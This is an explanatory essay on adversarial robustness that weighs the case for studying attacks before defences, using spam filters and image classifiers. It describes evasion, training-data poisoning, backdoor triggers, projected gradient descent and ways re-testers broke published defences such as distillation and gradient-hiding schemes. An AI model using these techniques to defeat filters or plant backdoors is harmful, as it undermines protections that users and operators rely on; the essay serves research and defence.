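# Adversarial robustness and trustworthy AI: the case for studying attacks before defences

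## What adversarial robustness is, and the argument for studying attacks first

Adversarial robustness measures how well a system that learns from data performs against the worst behaviour that a specified attacker can produce. The attacker may tamper with the system's inputs, with the data it learns from, or with the updates that other machines send while training a shared model. Research on the subject is usually called adversarial machine learning, and it is older than most of today's AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, traces early attacks to a 1988 paper and to work on spam filters in 2004.

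Much of this research starts from attacks. Researchers usually justify this by saying that nobody can protect a system without knowing how it fails. That justification combines at least three claims, and the evidence for them differs considerably. A spam filter is a convenient example for introducing the terms needed to separate these claims, since almost everyone has one and some people earn a living by evading it.

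### How to attack a spam filter

Several research teams have attacked the spam filter SpamBayes. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), the filter gives each word a spam score based on how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. It then scores the whole message and uses two thresholds to classify it as spam, legitimate or unsure.

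Evasion means changing an input at the time of use so that a trained model gets it wrong. A spammer can do this by adding words that appear mostly in legitimate mail, until they outweigh the words that mark the message as spam. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek tested this "good word attack" on two kinds of statistical filter in 2005. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) reports that a fairly small number of easily found words let about half of the blocked spam through.

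Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker corrupts the training data or updates so that the resulting model performs worse or does what he wants. Spam filters are vulnerable to this because they learn from incoming mail, and anyone can send mail. In 2008 Blaine Nelson and colleagues showed that messages containing a whole dictionary could make SpamBayes unusable. Once the filter has trained on them as spam, it treats every word in the dictionary as stronger evidence of spam, and legitimate mail ends up in the junk folder. Hotoğlu and colleagues report that one of Nelson's defences blocked the dictionary messages completely. It did less well against focused attacks, where the attacker knows something about the message he wants the filter to block.

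A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose a spammer slips a few hundred messages containing an odd phrase into the training mail, all labelled "legitimate". The filter works normally on mail without the phrase but lets through any spam that contains it. As Vassilev and colleagues point out, the attacker must act at both stages, planting the trigger during training and using it afterwards.

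These attacks don't mean much without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For example, a spammer might want his advertisement to reach the inbox. He doesn't know the word scores, but he can open a free account and see what arrives, and he may add up to ten words as long as the link stays readable. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a defence without a threat model is often not falsifiable. They also argue that attackers should stay within the defence's threat model. If a defence promises to resist ten added words, a spammer who gets through by respelling the existing words has shown that the promise is of limited use without breaking it.

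The "knows" part has its own terms. With white-box access the attacker has full knowledge of the system: its training data, design and parameters. With black-box access he can at most send inputs and watch what comes out. Grey-box covers whatever lies between. Black-box access is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who evaded the email protection of Proofpoint, a security company, by training a stand-in model of their own and using what they learned from it against the real one. (That was a demonstration, and no attack in the wild came of it.)

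An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it is meant to break. Hotoğlu and colleagues describe a defence against good words that cuts each email into segments and has the filter judge them as a collection, so that a block of innocent words at the end no longer hides the sales pitch at the top. This defence may look excellent when tested against the old attack, which puts the innocent words in a block at the end. But a spammer who had read about the segments would spread innocent words through all of them, and only that attack tests the defence.

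### Why average accuracy is not enough

Hotoğlu and colleagues cite the figure that Gmail blocks 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That figure is an average over the mail people happened to send, so it doesn't measure how well the filter works against an attacker who studies what got through before choosing the next message. They also describe an earlier experiment in which small changes to the characters of a few important words cut a classifier's accuracy from 99% to 40% on a well-known collection of Enron emails. More random testing does not help much, because an attacker searches for the rare failures that random trials are likely to miss. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of distinguishing a system that fails one time in a billion from one that never fails.

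People rely on filters and more consequential AI systems, and others profit when those systems make mistakes. Robustness therefore counts as part of trustworthy AI, the umbrella term for the qualities that would justify relying on such systems. *Trustworthy AI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists safety and robustness as one of six dimensions, alongside fairness, explainability, privacy, accountability and environmental well-being. Some lawmakers now require robustness.

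### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark for image classifiers, define robust accuracy as the fraction of inputs on which a model gives the right answer under every change the threat model allows. In a notation that suits emails as well as images:

$$\mathrm{RA}(f) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{x' \in \Delta(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big]$$

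Here $f$ is the filter, $x$ is a message, $y$ is its true label, and $D$ is the stream of mail the messages come from. $\Delta(x)$ is the set of all versions of $x$ that the attacker may produce, including $x$ itself. $\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}$ is 1 if the filter classifies a version correctly and 0 otherwise. The minimum is therefore 0 if the filter misclassifies any allowed version, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the result over the mail. Ordinary accuracy is the same formula without the minimum.

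The minimum is the hard part to compute. If a filter adds up word scores and the spammer may add ten different words, the worst case is easy to check by adding the ten most innocent words in the vocabulary and seeing whether the message still counts as spam. In a neural network, the effect of one word depends on the others, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words offers more than 10<sup>40</sup> ways to pick ten, which is too many to try. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is intractable in general, and NP-hard (roughly, no efficient method is known and most experts doubt there is one) even for networks with one layer under the usual limits on image changes.

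So researchers bracket the number instead. Any particular attack $a$ picks one allowed version, $a(x)$, of each message. The filter's success on that version can be no lower than its success on the worst version, so accuracy under the attack is at least as high as robust accuracy. A proof works from the other side. Let $c(x,y)$ equal 1 only for messages where someone has proved that every allowed version gets the right label. Those messages certainly count towards robust accuracy, and there may be more that nobody has managed to prove. Together:

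$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \;\le\; \mathrm{RA}(f) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(a(x))=y\}\big]$$

Take 100 spam messages and a neural filter that catches 90 of them when nobody interferes.

| What somebody did | Messages still right | What follows for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean mail) | 90 | at most 90% |
| Weak attack: add common words | 70 | at most 70% |
| Stronger attack: query the filter to choose the words | 20 | at most 20% |
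| Certificate: proof that no allowed change works | 10 | at least 10% |

Robust accuracy on these messages lies between 10% and 20%. If the developers had stopped testing after the weak attack, they would have reported 70% without making any arithmetical mistake. Ten messages survived the stronger attack but have not been proved robust, and the next attack may beat all, some or none of them. Only another proof can raise the lower bound above 10%, however many attacks fail, so attacks can refute a defence but never establish that it is robust.

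Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, use the term "obscurity" for the gap between a model's real weakness and the weakness that a given attack finds. A defence can score well because it is robust or because it is obscure to the attack used, and the score does not distinguish between the two. Exact search can close the gap for some models. The method in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) tightened both the upper and lower bounds for every image network in its experiments. But exact methods do not scale to large networks, and a certificate covers only the inputs checked, under the specified threat model. Carlini and colleagues stress that a certificate offers no proof about new inputs, which are the ones users care about.

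### The argument, premise by premise

With that in hand, one can set out the case for attack-first research properly. It needs seven premises.

1. A defence succeeds only if every attack within the threat model fails, while the attacker needs just one that works.
2. The defender commits first, and the attacker designs his attack afterwards.
3. The attacker knows how the defence works.
4. A failed attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose one.
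5. For most learning systems in use, nobody can prove a useful lower bound.
6. A defender cannot guard against a kind of interference that nobody has thought of.
7. Effort spent on attacks reduces harm more than the same effort spent on defences.

The third premise is Kerckhoffs's principle, stated by the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a key. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning and allow a defender to keep something secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A spam filter's word scores meet neither condition well, because retraining on similar mail would produce similar scores and a spammer with a test account can work out many of them. A random choice that the filter makes anew for each message would meet both.

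The best argument for assuming that an attacker can see inside the model is that this covers weaker attackers too. A spam filter that withstands someone who knows everything about it also withstands someone who knows less, but a filter that withstands the less informed attacker may fail against the other. White-box access also permits the strongest attacks, so it gives the tightest upper bound on robustness, a point that *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) links to the same principle. An obvious objection is that the assumption is paranoid. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) recalls that Lowd and Meek thought it unrealistic to suppose that a spammer could see inside the filter, and defenders who do suppose it may give up accuracy to stop opponents they will never meet. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False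 Sense of Security* (2018) proposes a minimum assumption that seems hard to object to, which is that the attacker knows the architecture and the training algorithm and can query the model.

*The Attacker Moves Second* takes its title from the second premise, about who moves first. In it, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that a defence should be judged by how it fares against the strongest attacker who adapts to it. This order of moves is a little too simple for a spam filter, because the provider can retrain it next week and the spammer can then respond again. Lowd and Meek speculated that regular retraining was the only effective answer to good words. The order matters much more when a defender cannot easily revise what he has released.

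### Three claims that people run together

The first conclusion people draw, the design claim, is that a defender must know the possible attacks before designing a defence. It rests on the sixth premise, that nobody guards against what nobody has thought of. The claim looks right about kinds of attack but too strong about individual attacks. *Non-Negative Networks* describes a filter built so that added words cannot count in a message's favour. This rules out every good word attack, including those no spammer has tried, so its designers didn't need a list of them. They did need to know that spammers add words, which Lowd and Meek's attack had made clear. The design offers no such guarantee against a spammer who misspells the incriminating words.

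The test claim, that a defence is credible only after adaptive attacks on it have failed, is the best supported of the three. If an attacker who arrives last and knows the design needs only one success, then earlier attacks are a poor guide. A failed attack also gives only an upper bound on robustness, so testers need to try hard. For these reasons, Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" and want a defence's own authors to do their best to break it. However, the claim depends on the fifth premise. Vassilev and colleagues write that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack security proofs of the kind cryptographers often rely on, which leaves most mitigations resting on the observation that they appear to work. Where a certificate covers the threat that matters, the proof makes the defence credible, and failed attacks are at most a check for errors in the proof.

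The priority claim, the most ambitious of the three, is that research effort should go to attacks first, or more to attacks than to defences. People tend to infer it from the other two claims, but it doesn't follow from them. The design claim concerns the order of work inside a project, which is compatible with spending a tenth of the budget on attacks. The test claim requires a defence to test, so a field that neglected defences would soon have nothing worth attacking. Only the seventh premise, about where effort does most good, supports the priority claim directly, and it is an empirical bet.

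The evidence on that bet is mixed. Carlini and colleagues observed in 2019 that attack research had flourished while progress on defences was slow. This could mean that defences are hard and need more diagnosis, or that the field already had plenty of diagnosis. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers, thought defenders were losing. He expected robustness to come mainly from the system around the model, through redundant components and people who can step in, which is a reason to fund work other than new attacks on the model. It also matters whether real attackers use the methods researchers study. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images rather than using the optimisation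 methods common in the academic literature.

### The comparison with cryptanalysis

Attack-first research has its best record in cryptography. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (published in a magazine in May 2020 and reposted on Schneier on Security in February 2023), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier says that adversarial machine learning reminds him of cryptanalysis, the study of code-breaking, in the 1990s. Attacks came easily then too, and new defences were broken soon after publication. Academics broke ciphers they had thought secure, designers applied the lessons, and the science eventually settled down, as he expects machine learning to do.

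His main warning, however, is that he expects attackers to defeat learning systems the way they defeat encryption, through the much weaker software around them. Outside academic papers, hardly anyone breaks the mathematics of encryption. Researchers have 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier classifies as a gun, but an intruder who breaks into the computer and swaps the labels "turtle" and "gun" gets the same result far more easily, and adversarial robustness would not stop him. Similarly, a spammer could get past a spam filter by breaking into the mail server and adding his own address to the list of trusted senders.

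The warning counts against the priority claim but not the other two. Schneier wants attack research to continue, partly because it teaches people how these systems work. He also recognizes that his comparison is limited, because machine learning has nothing like the mathematical soundness of cryptography. The settling-down he predicts is therefore more a hope than a trend. An attack through the input is also safer for the attacker than a break-in, since he uses the system as intended, and it may scale better. For spam, scale seems to be the deciding factor. A spammer already sends a million messages, and changing ten words in each takes almost no extra effort, whereas breaking into a million mail servers is infeasible.

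How far this holds elsewhere depends on the case, and four questions help to settle it. What did researchers learn from the attack? What defence did people build in response? Did the defence survive later attacks by people who knew how it worked? Did anyone outside a laboratory have the means and a motive to carry out the original attack?

The last is often the hardest, even for spam. Paul Graham, whose essays helped to make statistical filters popular, played down the danger from random words, arguing that even one incriminating word like "viagra" carries so much statistical weight. The review *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) disagrees, partly because of the number of attack methods that researchers had published. But that number measures what researchers have done, and someone has to look at actual spam to find out whether spammers were using those methods too.

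## Image classifiers: published defences and the attacks that broke them

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "truck" or "frog" to a picture. Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to make these programs robust, and most of the defences that others re-tested have failed. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI agents that try to break such defences, reports over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Two approaches, adversarial training and randomised smoothing, have lasted much better.

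### Small changes, wrong labels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Two research groups published versions of the idea in 2013, for different reasons.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues wanted designers to find security weaknesses before attackers exploited them. Their paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented at a conference in 2013), mainly targets software that detects malicious PDF files. Such a detector computes a score for each file and flags the file if the score is positive. The attack calculates the gradient of the score, which is how much the score would change if each feature of the file changed a little. It then alters the features in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and repeats the process. Whenever the total change exceeds a set limit, the attack brings it back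 to that limit. Attackers who cannot see inside the detector can use a stand-in model, as in the Proofpoint demonstration.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a barely visible change could produce a wrong label for every network and image tested. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, classified a whole column of the paper's altered photographs as ostriches. Random noise did much less damage. A network still classified about half of the handwritten digits correctly when noise had made them hardly readable, but it got none right after adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different data. An attacker can therefore often prepare examples on their own network, although transfer was uneven, with the other networks' error rates in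 the digit experiments ranging from 2% to 87%.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that such small changes matter because many tiny effects add up. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker moves each of $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum, and the weights have an average size of $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$.

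CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually let the attacker change each by up to 8 levels. With an average weight of 0.01:

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

Each input contributes only about 0.0003. But if the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in ordinary logistic regression, a shift of 0.96 lowers a classifier's confidence in the right label from 70% to 47%, which is enough to flip a two-way decision. Random noise of the same size does little harm because the changes mostly cancel out. With weights of equal size, it would typically shift the score by less than 0.02.

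Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are designed to behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. If so, an attack that works on linear models should work on networks too. Their "fast gradient sign method" computes the gradient once and changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, in whichever direction increases the network's error. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The allowed change was large, a quarter of the range from black to white, but people could still read the digits.

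### Projected gradient descent

A single step works less well once the network curves, because the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the image. Projected gradient descent, which has become the standard attack, therefore takes many small steps:

1. Start from the original image plus a small random change.
2. Compute the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the true label a low probability, and then its gradient for every colour value.
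3. Move each value by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value has moved further than the limit allows, set it back to the limit. Then return to step 2.

In symbols, with $x_i$ for the image after $i$ rounds, $y$ for its true label, $L$ for the loss and $\alpha$ for the step size:

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

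$\mathrm{Proj}_B$ moves the image back into $B$, the set of images within the limit. Suppose one colour value is 120 in the original, so the attacker may use anything from 112 to 128. The random start puts it at 123, the step size is 2, and the gradient points towards a brighter pixel. The value goes to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. By then thousands of other values have also changed, and the gradient may now point towards a darker pixel, so the value comes down again. Biggio and colleagues used essentially the same procedure on PDF files.

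The attack depends on a useful gradient, so a defence can stop it either by removing the network's errors or by making the gradient useless while the errors remain. A useless gradient is one source of what Uesato and colleagues call obscurity.

### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported that distillation cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. The method uses two networks of the same size. The teacher learns from ordinary labels, and the student then learns from the teacher's probabilities, which might be 80% "seven" and 20% "one" for a sloppy 7. They hoped these softer labels would keep the student from fitting its training data too closely and would remove the blind spots where adversarial examples lie.

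The weakness of defensive distillation came from how it scales scores during training. Networks produce a raw score for each label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Defensive distillation divides the raw scores by a constant, such as 100, during training but not afterwards. The distilled network compensates by learning raw scores about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured the average combined size of the scores at 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

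Suppose an ordinary network scores "truck" two points above "frog", and there are no other labels. Softmax then gives "frog" a probability of about 12%. If the gap grows to 200 points, the probability falls to about 10<sup>-87</sup>, which a computer using standard 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient is also rounded to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow and stops. Papernot and colleagues had noticed that gradients shrank by a factor of 10<sup>30</sup> and used this to explain their results. They were right about why the attacks failed, but they could not tell from this whether the adversarial examples had gone.

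Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke defensive distillation in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They shrank the scores again before the softmax, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and made the network give their chosen wrong label on 96.4% of digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their longer paper introduced attacks that work on the raw scores, and these succeeded on 100% of images, whether or not the network was distilled. The fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks after the same rescaling, so an evaluator who tried only that attack would have wrongly concluded that the defence worked. Carlini and Wagner did not know why it failed.

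### Ten detectors

By 2017 some researchers had turned from labelling adversarial examples correctly to detecting and rejecting them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Six did much worse than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not know that a detector existed. Against an attacker who knew everything, five gave no protection, three gave very little, and two helped only on simple images.

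Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues built a detector that takes the output of the classifier's inner layers as input. It caught 99% of examples made with simple attacks. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of examples from a stronger attack aimed only at the classifier, but it also rejected 28% of normal images. An attack designed to fool the detector as well evaded it completely, with changes that were still invisible.

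An attacker can fool a classifier and its detector together with a fairly general method. The attacker treats "adversarial" as an eleventh label beside the ten ordinary ones, combines the classifier and detector into a single function, and runs a standard attack on it. A detector by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker ignored it. It caught none from the combined attack, which needed changes only 10% larger on average.

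Some detectors relied on a quirk of the dataset. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel found that adversarial digits differ from natural ones in certain statistical components. The difference came from the borders of MNIST images, which are almost always pure black in natural digits and slightly grey in altered ones. An attacker can avoid this difference by leaving the border unchanged, and it did not appear on CIFAR-10.

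The detector that resisted attack best runs the network many times, switching off randomly chosen parts each time, and rejects images on which the answers vary. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the examples. They traced the failure to the function they were optimising, replaced it with one that averages over many random versions of the network, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the new attack had to change images about five times as much as it would to fool an undefended network, but the changes were still too small to see. Carlini and Wagner called randomisation the most promising direction for future work.

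That episode complicates the test claim. Most defence papers in 2017 contained no adaptive attack, so asking for one was an improvement. But in this case two of the most experienced attackers in the field had tried an adaptive attack and failed, even though the defence was breakable. A failed attack is better evidence that a defence works if the attackers looked hard for the reason the attack failed.

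### Defences that hid their gradients

The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference known as ICLR, accepted nine papers for 2018 with uncertified schemes for resisting or detecting adversarial examples that claimed to hold against an attacker who knows the whole system. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested all nine. Seven relied on hidden gradients (the "obfuscated gradients" of the title). They broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that each paper had set for the attacker. Where the designers had published comparable figures, the results look like this:

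| Defence | What it does | Accuracy under attack, as claimed | As re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (strongest version) | Rebuilds the image, for instance from patches of clean images | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
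| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards one that a generative model rates as more probable | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on attacks made against an earlier network | 16% | 15% |

(The rows use different images and limits, so they say little about which defence is better.)

A simplified defence shows how a gradient can disappear while the classifier's errors remain. Suppose a program rounds every colour value to the nearest ten before classifying the image. Values of 122 and 123 both become 120, so the slope there is zero and the attacker can't use the gradient to decide which way to change the value. But if he may raise it by up to eight, he can change 122 to 130, which stays 130 after rounding. The network's input then rises by ten, from 120 to 130, although he changed the image by only eight, so the rounding has slightly helped him.

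Athalye and colleagues got round this by replacing the awkward step only in the backward pass, where an attacker works back through the network's layers to compute the gradient. The forward pass, which computes the network's output, still runs the real defence, including the rounding. The backward pass treats the rounding as if it left values unchanged, with a slope of 1. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but it is good enough over many rounds. They named the method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. For thermometer encoding, which turns a value of 0.66 into 1111110000, they replaced the encoding's steps with a smooth ramp, and accuracy without adversarial training fell from a claimed 50% to 0%. Making the replacement in both passes worked far less well on the two defences they mention.

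Randomised defences hide the gradient in another way. A gradient computed for one random draw may point in the wrong direction for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. The designers of the resizing defence had considered a stronger attack of this sort but wrongly dismissed it as "computationally impossible".

Athalye and colleagues also listed five symptoms of hidden gradients: one-step attacks do better than repeated ones, attacks without access to the network do better than attacks with it, attacks with no limit on the change still fail, random guessing finds errors that the gradient missed, and raising the limit brings no more success. These are signs that the attack is malfunctioning, since an attacker with more information, more steps or more freedom should never do worse. The thermometer paper's own results showed the second symptom. Adversarial examples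 made for another network cut accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access cut it only to 80%.

People then began to use the list as a test of robustness, which its makers had not intended. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out that a defence can hide its gradients without showing the five symptoms. They were writing about defences that inject random noise into the network, for which passing the test had become a common argument for robustness.

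### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Published defences continued to fail even after designers began running adaptive attacks on their own work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences tested this way by their designers rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and broke all of them, reducing accuracy substantially below the published figures. Most of the defences added no robustness, since the attacks reduced their accuracy to the level of a baseline model. The designers of all but one defence replied when contacted, and they accepted that the attacks worked.

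The adaptive tests often went wrong because the designers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without asking what was different about theirs. Some had also optimised a poor target, such as a quantity that can be high while the label is still correct, in which case even a perfect search may fail. Others had built complicated attacks to match complicated defences, when one or two components provided all the protection and a simple attack on those would have been enough. In every case the successful attack was simpler than the one in the original paper.

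One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image made the output change abruptly. Its designers intended this to destroy the gradient, two years after Athalye and colleagues had broken seven defences that did the same. Publishing an attack evidently doesn't guarantee that later designers will learn from it.

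Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they studied, but this is not an estimate of how many defences fail in general. They chose papers that reviewers had found sound and that each illustrated a different idea, without regard to how the attacks turned out. They add that some of the techniques might still help in another form. The result shows that peer review was a poor guide to whether a defence worked, even when the paper included adaptive tests.

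Tramèr and colleagues used only tools that were already in the literature, and they describe the problem as one of method. So by 2020 the field had enough kinds of attack but wasn't applying them carefully enough to each new defence. Tramèr and colleagues doubt that this work can be automated, since no single strategy broke all thirteen defences. That is a good reason to pay for skilled testing, but a much weaker reason to invent more attacks.

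### Adversarial training

The claims in two of the nine ICLR papers held up in the 2018 re-test. Both papers described defences that train the network on adversarial examples. The more important paper was by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried this idea in 2014, when they mixed fast-gradient examples, with their correct labels, into the training of a digit classifier. Its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on random noise of the same size instead, the error rate stayed between 86% and 90%. This is good evidence that knowing the attack helped. Random noise almost never produces the harmful combination of changes, so the network learns nothing about it.

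Mądry and colleagues put the approach in a general form. With $\theta$ for the network's weights, $\ell$ for the loss and $\delta$ for the attacker's change, training looks for

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^N} \ell(x+\delta;\, y;\, F_\theta)\Big]$$

The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the change within the limit that does the most damage to the current network $F_\theta$. The defender then has to solve the outer minimum by finding weights that keep even this damage small on average. The whole objective closely resembles the definition of robust accuracy in the previous section, but it uses a smooth loss instead of a count of right and wrong answers so that training can improve the network gradually. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with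 projected gradient descent. For each batch of images, they attack the current network for several rounds and then adjust the weights to classify the attacked images correctly.

Athalye and colleagues found no sign that the defence hid its gradients. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes limited to 8 levels, they measured 47% accuracy under attack for the defended network, while the same attacks reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to almost zero.

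How well adversarial training works depends heavily on the quality of its inner attack. The thermometer designers combined their encoding with adversarial training but used a weak attack of their own, and the network learned to resist that one. A stronger attack cut its accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training reached alone. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same pattern in several later combinations. Better attacks thus exposed bad defences and also supplied the training examples for the best practical defence, which would have been worse if its designers had had only weak attacks.

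Adversarial training with a seven-round attack takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because each training step first needs seven gradient calculations. It also lowers accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified about 87% of these correctly, compared with 95% for a similar network with ordinary training. Later teams improved accuracy both under attack and on clean images by using much larger networks and large quantities of synthetic training images. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% under attack and 94% on clean images, with the same limit of 8 levels. That is still a gap of 20 percentage points, on a task with only ten labels and thumbnail-sized pictures. The 74% is also only an upper bound, because it was measured with particular attacks and stronger ones might lower it.

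*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as a defence that still withstands attack but scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs and does not carry over from one threat model to another. For example, a network trained to resist small changes to every pixel may fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few.

### Randomised smoothing

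Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing comes with a proof. It relies mainly on random noise, which worked badly in the ICLR defences. The method turns any classifier $f$ into a new one. To label an image, the new classifier adds random noise to many copies of it, runs $f$ on each, and returns the most common answer. The noise added to each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

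Suppose $f$ returns "truck" on a share $p_A$ of all possible noisy copies, and no other label on more than $p_B$. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the vote must then stay "truck" for every altered image within a distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

from the original. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a share into a number of standard deviations. Distance here is the ordinary straight-line kind, the square root of the sum of squared changes, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.

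The proof works because a small change to the image barely moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. The old and new clouds overlap almost entirely, which limits how far the votes can shift, whatever $f$ is. In the worst case, $f$ splits the space of images with a flat boundary, placed so that the attacker's change pushes as many copies across it as possible. Calculating that case gives the formula. The proof does not depend on gradients or on how the attacker finds the change, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier and uses methods that nobody has yet invented.

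If $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33 and the certified radius $R$ is about 0.58. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the usual 8 levels moves the image a distance of 1.74, three times the certified radius. If the attacker changes every value by the same amount, the certificate holds only for changes of less than 2.7 levels.

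The method also has practical drawbacks. Nobody can try every possible noisy copy, so the shares are estimated from samples and the certificate holds only with high probability. A thousand unanimous votes are enough to establish that $p_A$ is above 99%, because a lower share would produce them less than once in 20,000 tries, but collecting them means running the network a thousand times for one image. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise.

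As evidence on the design claim, smoothing resembles the spam filter in which added words cannot help a message. Smoothing's designers had learned from attackers that small changes cause errors, but they didn't need projected gradient descent or any other particular attack. Adversarial training, the other lasting approach, cannot run without a particular attack, so it needed much more than a general idea of what interference to expect.

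### Who needs invisible changes?

These defences and attacks all assume an attacker who may only change each pixel slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues asked who this attacker is supposed to be. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter can usually crop it, rotate it or choose another picture. These attackers need an input that works, and it rarely has to be almost identical to a particular original. Gilmer and colleagues were right that most papers had not identified anyone who would need to keep the changes small, though whether any real attackers do so is an empirical question.

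Researchers who work with small changes can reasonably reply that an attacker with more freedom can also make small changes, so a classifier that fails on invisible changes fails against that attacker too. An exact limit on the attacker also makes claims easy to check. Without one, Athalye and colleagues could not have shown that seven defences failed under the conditions set in their own papers. Invisibility also matters in some settings, such as when a human moderator looks at the picture too.

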